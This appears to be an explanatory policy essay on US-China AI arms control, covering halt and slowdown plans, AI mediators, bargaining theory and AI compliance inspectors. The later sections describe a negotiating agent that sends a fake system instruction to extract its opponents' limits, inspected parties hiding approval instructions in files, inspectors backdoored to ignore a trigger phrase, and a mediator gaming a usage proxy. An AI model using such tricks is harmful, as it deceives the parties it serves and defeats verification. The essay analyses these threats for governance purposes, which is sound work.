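A halt that held would remove the commitment problem, because neither state would expect the other to pull ahead in AI. But the United States would have to sacrifice a great deal, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft. It would give up its technological lead, all members would forgo useful AI, and inspections could leak secrets. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

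Other critics think a halt would not last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but New START broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He argues that chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI and no inspector could find every project. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to delay this, but Alexander thinks preventing it altogether might require authoritarian measures or slow the whole economy.

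### A slower climb

Alexander was explaining the second design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he helped write. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The plan is a story in which the US government makes only good choices and other governments behave as expected.

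The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the world's chips, and that a country using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. From the early 2030s, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment until about 2040.

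In the story, China agrees because it shares some of the American fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The United States agrees because it can't slow down safely while China keeps going. The deal falls within the bargaining range because each side gets something it values more than its chances in the race.

The plan must also address shifts in power that happen without cheating. Once AI drives the economy, even a modest difference in growth could quickly make one country dominant. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines this growth to special economic zones that both governments can monitor.

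The main criticism is that if the deal collapses, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could happen much faster, because the plan holds back AI software but lets the stock of computing power grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to piling up fuel beside a fire. Forethought estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

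| Deal collapses in | Computing power | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for progress that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 times | Less than a day |

The ten-period example shows why this is dangerous. Governments have some time to bargain if a shift in power takes a year, but almost none if it takes two weeks. A government that suspected the other of preparing to break the deal would be strongly tempted to break it first.

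Under Plan A, the United States and China would each threaten to destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them permission to continue. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same conditions.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres in response, China could expect to lose its own data centres and much of its economy. The United States might also have copied its new AI somewhere safe before the attack, in which case China would suffer these losses without catching up. China would have a good reason to carry out the threat only if its leaders were still convinced that a rapid intelligence explosion would probably end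 in a loss of control. This is also a commitment problem, because each state has to promise to do something it would hate to do when the time came. Forethought suggests leaving the decision to a highly reliable AI.

It also proposes that governments first limit chips and factories, and let software advance slowly. If that proved to be a mistake, they could build more computers later, but it would be very hard to give up computers they had already built. According to *Plan A*'s suggestions for further research, a version based on limiting computing power could meet the objection and would be easier to enforce. But developers with few chips may rely on AI whose reasoning people cannot read, which is harder to align.

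Forethought's other worry is that the plan would strengthen China. China would come much closer to the United States in computing power, and it would learn the best American algorithms, because companies would have to publish them. If the treaty then failed, the United States would be worse off than if it had never signed. The United States could therefore refuse to sign out of the same fear of future weakness that might drive China to attack.

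### A trade of knowledge for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have proposed a more limited pact, in which the leader shares knowledge with the laggard and the laggard stops racing. It suits a race in which the laggard will probably lose but increases the danger by trying to win.

A hypothetical example shows when such a pact could work. Suppose the benefits of AGI are worth 10 and go to the winner. The leader has an 80% chance of winning, and a race carries a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The expected value of racing is 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 for the leader and 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4 for the laggard. If the laggard drops out, the leader can proceed more slowly and the chance of disaster falls to 5%, so the two have an expected 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to divide. Both gain if the laggard gets between 1.4 and 3.9.

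But the knowledge itself might help the laggard race. If it raises the laggard's chance of winning to 50%, breaking the pact is worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, so the leader has to offer more than that to keep the laggard out of the race. If it raises the chance to 60%, breaking the pact is worth 4.2, which is more than the leader is willing to give, so no pact is possible.

The leader should therefore share things that are valuable but of little use in building AGI, such as new medicines or access to a finished AI system. It could also share nothing until it had won, but the laggard would then have to trust a state that no longer needed its cooperation. Mueller adds that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack.

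### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these designs would require. After a summit in late September 2026, they said they would keep talking about advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents to each other. The US government calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA did not expect the talks to lead to technological cooperation or comprehensive rules.

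The channel could help when one government knows something the other doesn't. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick, credible warning could prevent a reprisal. The July attack on Hugging Face was unintended, and Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

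The two governments would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo points out that neither government can report incidents it does not know about, so each would need to require its own AI companies to report serious ones.

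He also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off on a small scale. To prove that a cyberattack was an accident, a government may have to explain what its AI can do and how it escaped.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggested that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes a bargain harder, because the United States will want terms that reflect its lead, while China will want them to reflect the position it expects to reach.

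The two presidents met again in China in November 2026, the month of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

Without a text, it's unclear what the agreement forbids. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in each decision, but may not be exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI. Each side would also find it hard to check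 whether the other was keeping its word, since a missile launch looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

Neither the incident channel nor the understanding on military decisions limits how fast the two countries develop AI, how large a model their companies may train or what tests they must run before using the model. Trump said at the APEC summit that AI needed careful watching but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

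## AI as a mediator in negotiations

The United States and China reached their few understandings about AI through summits and official talks. An AI mediator would do part of this work by proposing terms and carrying messages between the two governments. It could not inspect a data centre or punish a state that broke an agreement, and either government could ignore its advice.

Such a mediator is most useful when a worthwhile deal exists and the two sides have not found it. It can do little about a commitment problem. In the ten-period example, A attacked even though it was certain of B's strength, so clearer messages would not have prevented the attack. At most, a mediator could have proposed terms that slowed B's rise.

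### What a mediator would do

A mediator first has to learn what each side wants. An AI could privately ask each delegation to choose the better treaty from each of several hypothetical pairs. If a delegation would accept two more inspections a year in return for a 10% higher limit on chips, that choice shows how it weighs inspections against chips.

The mediator then looks for a package that suits both sides. Suppose a treaty has to settle how many chips each state may use and how often inspectors may visit. Getting its way on chips is worth 8 points to state A and 2 to state B, while getting its way on inspections is worth 2 to A and 8 to B. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5. If A decides on chips and B decides on inspections, each gets 8. People can easily find this trade with two issues, but a treaty with ten issues and five options for each has nearly ten million possible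 packages (5^10). An AI that knew both sides' priorities could score them all.

The AI could also draft the text and test it for loopholes, for example by playing a government lawyer who wants to evade each clause. A treaty that simply repeated the two presidents' understanding on human involvement in military decisions would probably fail this test.

### Alice, Bob and Medi

Critch and Russell describe a game that researchers could use to train an AI mediator called Medi. Bob has the screen and controller of a video game but does not know its goal. Alice, on the other side of the world, knows the goal but has no controller. She can write Bob a message herself, which loses the team points to represent the effort of writing an email, or she can send him a message that Medi suggests, which loses no points. The team's score is Bob's score in the video game minus the deductions for Alice's messages.

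Suppose Alice's own message leads Bob to score 10 points but carries a 3-point penalty, for a net score of 7. Medi becomes useful once its suggestions lead Bob to score more than 7. Its early suggestions would be much worse than Alice's messages. The research problem is whether Medi could overtake her by practising with many different people and games.

In the next version, Alice and Bob have separate goals, and each one's actions affect both goals. Medi suggests messages to both and can also send them a joint message, which becomes a contract if both accept it. This is much closer to diplomacy. In the first version, the players share one score, so Alice has no reason to mislead anyone, but here she might do better by hiding what she wants.

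Critch and Russell also want researchers to work out principles for sharing control of a powerful AI. A mediator may have to choose between closing a deal and treating both sides fairly. Suppose the United States and China each think they have a 70% chance of being ahead in AI in 2035. Medi proposes that whoever is ahead that year should get 80% of the control of a shared system and the other side 20%. Each side expects to get 62% of the control on average (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), which is better than an equal split, so both sign.

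But the two shares can only add up to 1, so at least one government is expecting too much. Whichever is behind in 2035 will wish it had taken the equal split, and may break the treaty. Critch and Russell conclude that the conflict between closing a deal and being fair disappears only if the two sides come to hold the same beliefs. Medi could try to bring their beliefs closer together, but a frank discussion of who is likely to be ahead might prevent a deal.

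### The limit on any mediator

Private information also limits what a mediator can achieve, however intelligent it is. Suppose state A runs a research project that alarms state B. If A ended the project, A would lose an amount c and B would gain an amount v. B could compensate A with trade concessions. Only A knows c and only B knows v, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c.

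A mediator might ask A for c and B for v and, if the reported v is higher, propose a price halfway between them. Suppose the true v is 0.8 and A reports c honestly. B gains 0.21 on average by claiming that v is only 0.53, compared with 0.16 if it is honest, because it pays less when a deal goes through. But the deal now fails whenever c is between 0.53 and 0.8, although both sides would have gained from it. A is similarly tempted to overstate c.

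The mediator could remove the temptation to misreport by setting each side's price independently of its own report. B would pay the cost that A reported, and A would receive the value that B reported. If c is 0.5 and v is 0.8, B pays 0.5 and A receives 0.8, so someone else has to supply the other 0.3. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why there is a shortfall. The mediator has to give each side the whole gain from the deal to make that side report honestly, but the deal produces that gain only once. In this example the average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the average gain from the deals.

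Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure lets a mediator secure every worthwhile deal if both sides may misstate their values, either side may refuse to take part when it expects to lose, and no outsider pays a subsidy. Their proof assumes that the two values are independent and that each could fall anywhere in its range, with the two ranges overlapping. It covers every set of bargaining rules, because a mediator could reproduce the outcome two calculating negotiators would reach under any of them by asking both sides for their values and giving neither a reason to lie.

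Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when c and v are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a mediator does best by making a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this with proposing a price of 1/2 and letting each side accept or refuse.

| Procedure | When a deal happens | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
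|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are always honest | v is greater than c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | v exceeds c by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The gain in the last row includes the broker's profit. A mediator that served its own interests could therefore do more damage than the private information.

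The best procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gain, because the deals it loses are the least valuable. It also doesn't need an intelligent mediator. Each side writes down a price, and if B's offer is higher than A's demand, they settle on the average. With c at 0.5 and v at 0.8, strategic negotiators would write 0.58 and 0.62 and agree on 0.6. If v were 0.7, B would offer only 0.55, less than A's demand of 0.58, and the deal would fail. A superintelligent mediator that knew only what the two sides chose to tell it could not do better on average.

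The loss can be larger when costs and values are distributed differently. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gain. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (2026) lists this bound as tight, meaning that no procedure can guarantee more than half in every case.

The limit does not apply when both sides already know that a deal is worthwhile. If ending the project costs A at most 0.4 and is worth at least 0.6 to B, both will accept a price of 0.5, whatever the exact figures are. A treaty to prevent a catastrophe that both governments fear may meet this condition. An AI could also help by estimating c and v from public evidence, since narrower ranges are less likely to overlap.

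Other assumptions of the theorem may not fit states either. It assumes that the parties value a sure gain of 0.5 the same as a 50% chance of gaining 1. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties can secure every worthwhile deal if they dislike risk enough. The result also depends on who owns what at the start. If two parties each own half of something, some procedures always give it to whichever values it more, which might help states that already share control of an AI. A mediator that could confidentially check what the parties told it would make it harder for them to lie, but it would then also be an inspector.

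### AI agents that negotiate with each other

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a contest to find out what makes such agents effective. Their 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. A later version of the study, described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), covers more than 180,000.

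Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less for themselves from those deals, while dominant agents got more. One participant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away from it. The overall winner planned systematically before each negotiation and reached agreement in 81% of them.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used a trick that would not work on a person. It sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list three offers, from their opening one to their best and final one, and promised that it would not see the answers. In the 2025 results it claimed more value than any other agent, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for opponent satisfaction. A mediator would be a better target for this trick than an opponent, because it might know how far both governments were willing to go. If one government extracted the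 other's limit, it could demand every concession up to that limit.

Language models can reach good deals even when each has information the other lacks. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested them on supply chain contracts. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and secured 95.4% of the possible gain. This is compatible with Myerson and Satterthwaite's 84%, which applies to one particular distribution of values and to negotiators who lie whenever it benefits them. The agents may have been more honest, or less skilled at lying. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational negotiators would have needed 1.25. The 95.4% does not account for that delay.

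More capable AI agents tend to get better terms. When Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings, the stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. In another case, an agent committed to paying $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. A 2% loss is small in a retail purchase, but a state that suspected its rival had the better negotiating AI might refuse to let AI agents negotiate for it. A single AI mediator serving both sides would avoid that imbalance if both trusted it to be neutral.

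### An AI that helps people agree

Each of these agents represented one side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which was closer to Medi. People in small groups each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one it expected to have the broadest support. The members criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

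Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that the AI would beat a professional. The statements were also not binding, so a person who favours higher taxes would gain little by hiding it from the AI. A government that reveals how many missiles it would give up may have to give them up. The experiment therefore supports the hope that an AI can find words that people with different views will accept, but it did not test the AI with parties that have a strong reason to lie.

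### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading language models in a much more hostile setting, as the heads of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes signalled intentions they did not mean to carry out. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

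These models were playing leaders and might behave quite differently as mediators. But the result raises a concern about the AIs that advise each side in a negotiation. If each government asks its own AI whether to accept a mediator's compromise, and those AIs treat every concession as a defeat, a good proposal may fail. Payne also cites experiments suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control. A leader could therefore gain an advantage in a crisis by handing decisions to a machine, but a mediator would then have no human decision-maker to persuade.

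### The danger of a persuasive mediator

A mediator has to be somewhat persuasive to be useful, but one that is too persuasive might talk a government into a bad deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

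*Artificial Influence* (2023) had already listed reasons to expect this. An AI can write many possible replies and choose the most persuasive, it does not tire, and it does not worry about its reputation as a person would. The last reason may matter most for mediation, because a human mediator caught deceiving one government would struggle to find work with another. An AI might not care about that, although the company that built it probably would.

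A mediator could do harm without anyone intending it. In Critch and Russell's story "The Corrupt Mediator", neighbouring governments use a company's software to negotiate laws and treaties. The company trains it to increase use of the product, as a proxy for doing a good job. The software learns to settle small disputes in ways that please the officials involved, while making the agreements between their governments more and more complicated. The governments come to depend on it for foreign affairs. Trade declines, and wars become more frequent. Training a mediator to maximise the number of signed treaties could fail in a similar way, since the easiest treaties to sign may be vague ones or bets like the one over 2035.

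The usual definition of alignment is little help here, because a mediator has two principals who want different things. The mediator could not do everything that both intend, and each would suspect it of favouring the other. The United States and China would also have to agree on who should build the mediator, even though the strongest models come from their own companies. Each country could instead supply a mediator, and the negotiators could consider only the proposals that both mediators recommend.

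Governments could also have their own lawyers and AI systems examine each proposal before their leaders heard the mediator's arguments. Private conversations are a harder problem, because a mediator needs them to learn what each side would accept but could also use them to mislead one side without the other noticing. If both governments could read everything the mediator wrote, they could catch deception more easily, but the mediator would learn much less.

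The persuasion results probably overstate the risk for a treaty that officials review for months, because a person deciding whether to donate has only a few minutes and no advisers. The results are more relevant to a crisis, when a president might have an hour to decide and could spend much of it talking to an AI.

### From experiments to states

The contest's organisers gave negotiators a list of priorities, but governments have no such list. A government's general staff might rank secrecy above everything while its trade ministry cared most about chip sales, so a mediator that asked both would get contradictory answers. An AI could help a government work out its priorities, but officials who expected to lose the argument over them would have a reason not to cooperate.

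The experiments also left out the hardest part of arms control, which is the risk that the other side will secretly break the agreement. Two agents settling the price of a chair did not face that risk, but the United States and China have to worry about hidden data centres. A mediator with no power to inspect or enforce does not remove that worry. It would help most where compliance is easy to see or where neither side gains much by cheating.

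The channel for reporting AI incidents is a good candidate for AI mediation, because the two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. A mediator could show each government 200 hypothetical cases, ask privately which ones it would want to hear about, and draft a definition that covers as many as possible of the cases both chose. Neither side would have to reveal its negotiating limits on anything important. Officials could read the whole definition before accepting it and test it on cases the mediator had not seen.

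## AI as an inspector of compliance

If the United States and China agreed not to train any AI above a certain size, each would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are running, how large its training runs are, and whether its researchers are secretly continuing forbidden work.

Chips are the easiest to check. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) points out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. They could instead verify chips' locations without visits, using timed signals exchanged between the chips and servers around the world. But that would require new or modified chips, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, partly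 because many small data centres can work together on one training run.

Finding out what the chips are running is harder. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched its uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that forbidden calculations leave no physical trace that distinguishes them from permitted ones. The owner therefore has to keep a log of what the chips did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the logged work to check that the results match. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7.1 million of these, the remaining 100,000 are too few for a banned training run that needs a million.

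A cruder method is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot train a large model together. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that this would probably not slow training much. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into trying out actions and scoring them, which needs little communication between groups. A developer could do that part on monitored chips and the rest on a small hidden cluster.

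| What to check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, counts and cameras | Available now, given access |
| Where the chips are | Chips that report their location | Needs new or modified chips with better security |
| What they run and how large the runs are | Logs, with samples re-run | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| What they run and how large the runs are | Limits on data flow between chips | Needs small changes to existing technology |
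| What they run and how large the runs are | A secure processor attached to each chip | One version could take under two years to design and test |
| Secret research | Whistleblowers and interviews | Well established in other fields |
| Secret research | AI review of code and plans | Similar tools exist, but not for hostile settings |

Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that most verification methods would need years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because of political obstacles.

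Secret research may be the hardest to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at full scale would take many more chips and be easier to notice.

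Governments would depend mainly on spies and informers to find the smallest projects. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. If AI systems come to do most of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project and can report it. But governments could monitor those AI systems more closely than they could legally monitor people.

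### Lessons from nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting the American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used inspection system for each type of treaty has no known major failure, but weaker, earlier systems failed. International inspectors originally focused on the nuclear sites that countries had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

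Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, inspecting AI chips need not be harder than the nuclear inspections that governments accepted. The most important preparation is developing a way to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. He also recommends setting up a modest system early, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

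*Who Watches?* (Uppsala University, 2026) found that 58 of the 61 ways of checking compliance with two-party arms control agreements relied on the parties checking each other. Permanent inspection bodies are more common in agreements among many states, and they use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often. The paper therefore suggests monitoring AI computing continuously and keeping visits as a backup. If the United States and China followed the usual two-party pattern, each would want its own equipment inside the other's data centres.

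### An inspector that forgets

Governments are unlikely to let a foreign expert read all of a company's code, logs and research plans, because of the inspection trade-off that makes arms control rare. An AI inspector might avoid this trade-off by reading everything, reporting only a verdict in a form both governments had agreed on in advance, and then being erased.

Researchers at Forethought call the idea automated arms inspection. They sketched it in 2026 with other AI tools for coordination, including automated negotiation and cheap arbitration of disputes. In their design, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and give it a list of questions. The auditor goes through one side's records and requests anything that seems to be missing. It reports its answers to both sides, along with how good its access was and whether it noticed attempts to mislead it. The auditor's servers then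 delete the records. The researchers think this is technically harder than some of their other ideas because it needs very high reliability. They suggest legal and financial audits as possible early uses.

*Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype. A version for governments would go through these steps:

1. Both governments write and sign a plan that lists the data the inspector will read, the questions it will answer and the form of its answers.
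2. They choose a model whose weights are public, so that each can examine and test its own copy.
3. They run the model in sealed hardware, and the inspected government feeds in its secret data.
4. A simple program releases only the agreed answer, which can be as short as yes or no.
5. They erase the model's memory and the data.

The prototype's sealed hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip. The computer's owner cannot read its contents, and the chip gives outsiders a signed record of which program it is running. If somebody changes the program, the record no longer matches. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a user can therefore learn which program is running from the chip itself, without relying on its operator.

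In the prototype's worked example, a user submits a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work. The model checks that the question is within the agreed limits, then sorts the conversations, and the company receives only the totals. The prototype runs such plans from start to finish, which shows that the steps work together. It is not yet secure, because anyone can log in as both parties, and no opponent has seriously tried to break it. *Auditor in a box* also gives no figures for how often the model answers correctly.

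Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes two other early systems. In one, Hausenloy and Li give Anthropic's Claude readings of a data centre's power use, temperature and memory, and ask it whether the chips are training a model or running one. In the other, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and answers only True, False, Unsure or Error. Cankaya lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem for such inspectors.

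### Sealing the inspector

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea. They may need to confirm that an object is a warhead, but measurements of its radiation could reveal its design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements, analyses them in isolation and shows the inspectors only the result. One such system, CIVET, uses simple hardware that both sides can examine and software that they develop together, and reports only "go" or "no-go". Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware to carry out one operation on a compressed set of radiation readings.

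An AI inspector would be vastly more complicated than a device that compares radiation readings. Engineers can check every part of such a device, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a language model and say how it will judge a file. The hardware is a problem too. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The trusted execution environments in today's commercial chips fall far short of that standard.

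Cankaya's solution is for the inspected state, its rival and a third party each to install a small cluster of computers in a guarded room at the data centre, rather than share one machine. The clusters would be connected to the outside only through tightly controlled links. All three would receive the same data and run the same checks, and nothing would leave the room unless their answers matched. The only parts both governments would have to trust are simple ones, such as optical fibres that split a signal so that each side can see what goes in and out. He thinks governments and companies would accept such a system only if it cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%.

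To confirm that a machine has erased what it read, the governments could fill its whole memory with random data and then request randomly chosen parts of that data. A machine that still held a hidden file would not have room for all the random data, so it would return some of the parts incorrectly. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. The test works only if the machine cannot fetch the random data from another computer.

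### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and let d be the probability of detection. On average, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dL. This is less than zero when

d > G/(G + L).

If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose from being caught, inspections deter cheating when they have more than a 50% chance of detecting it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than a 90% chance. A state that expected cheating to bring it a decisive advantage might think the gain was 99 times the loss, in which case even a 98% chance of being caught would not deter it.

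Inspectors can have a high chance of catching a violation by checking a fairly small number of random samples. If a proportion p of a state's AI work breaks the rules and inspectors check n random samples of it, the chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many samples they would need to check to make that chance high.

| Proportion of work that breaks the rules | Checks needed if G = L | Checks needed if G = 9L |
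|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

These numbers are the same for a small data centre and an enormous one. But a secret project of a given size makes up a smaller share of a larger country's computing, so it takes more checks to find.

The formula also holds only if the inspector recognises every violation it reads. If it recognises only half of them, it needs 460 checks instead of 230. If it always misses a particular kind of violation, no number of checks will detect that kind.

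Inspectors must also detect cheating before the cheater can use what it has gained. Suppose they have a 20% chance of discovering a secret project in any given month. If the project takes six months, they have a 74% chance of finding it before it is finished, which is enough to deter cheating when G = L. If faster AI research shortens the project to three months, the chance falls to 49%, which is no longer enough. When G = 9L, the project would have to take at least 11 months for inspections to deter it. The loss L depends on what other states do after they discover a breach, and they may be able to do very little once the cheater has a decisive advantage.

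Cankaya's design would preserve evidence so that later, better software could examine it again. A cheater would then have to fool future inspectors as well as present ones. This is a good deterrent to violations that bring an advantage slowly, but it matters less to a state that expects to win within the year.

### When the data are false

An AI inspector can only judge the evidence it is shown, and current models can be easy to fool. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports a test of two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, as reviewers of evidence about computer networks. The models reviewed six honest files and four altered copies of each. Every altered copy had one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw device output. Both models accepted all 30 files. A simple program with rules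 for these four defects rejected all 24 altered copies and accepted the six honest files.

Larger models might do better, and the program would miss any trick its rules did not cover. But a government would probably hide its deceptions more carefully than the researchers did. The result suggests using fixed rules wherever possible and leaving the AI only the questions that need judgement, such as whether a piece of code is a new training method.

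Making false data hard to produce would also help. In Cankaya's design, devices on a data centre's cables turn the data passing through into hashes, short codes that change completely if the data change. The rival government receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the owner must bring the matching data to the sealed room, where computers repeat the calculation. If the owner substitutes a more innocent file, its hash will not match. *If you can't trust then verify* describes thousands of such audits a day.

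The hashes and the AI inspector would do different jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops devices of this kind to help show that a cluster did no undeclared work, but leaves open whether the declared work was allowed. An owner might honestly record a calculation that breaks the treaty, and the AI inspector would need complete information to recognise the violation. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) warns that an automated inspector may pass a system that breaks the rules if it lacks the incriminating facts. Neither the hashes nor the AI could reveal anything about a data centre unknown to inspectors.

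The owner could also hide instructions in its files telling the inspector to approve them. Since the model's weights are public, the owner could test wordings on its own copy until one worked. *Auditor in a box* suggests listing several models in the plan and choosing one at random when the inspection starts. If the wording fools only one of four models and the other three report it, the owner has a 75% chance of being caught. That would deter cheating when G = L but not when G = 9L.

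### When the inspector has a hidden flaw

A government that helped build the inspector could train it to ignore violations in any file containing a certain phrase. The other government might test the model thousands of times without using that phrase. An unaligned AI could also mislead inspectors for reasons of its own. Scher says governments would have to make sure that an AI reviewing code was not trying to sabotage verification.

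Cankaya's separate computers protect against a tampered chip, but if all three run the same model, they share its flaws. Each government could bring its own model instead, so that a violation would have to get past both. The models would then sometimes disagree even when nobody was cheating. If each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and they made these mistakes independently, they would disagree about roughly 2% of them. At 2,000 audits a day, that is about 40 disputes a day.

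False alarms can also help a cheater. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, expects AI inspectors to raise so many false alarms that a cheater could persuade its rival to ignore them. If inspectors detected 90% of violations but officials followed up on only half of the alarms, the chance of being caught would be 45%, too low to deter cheating even when G = L.

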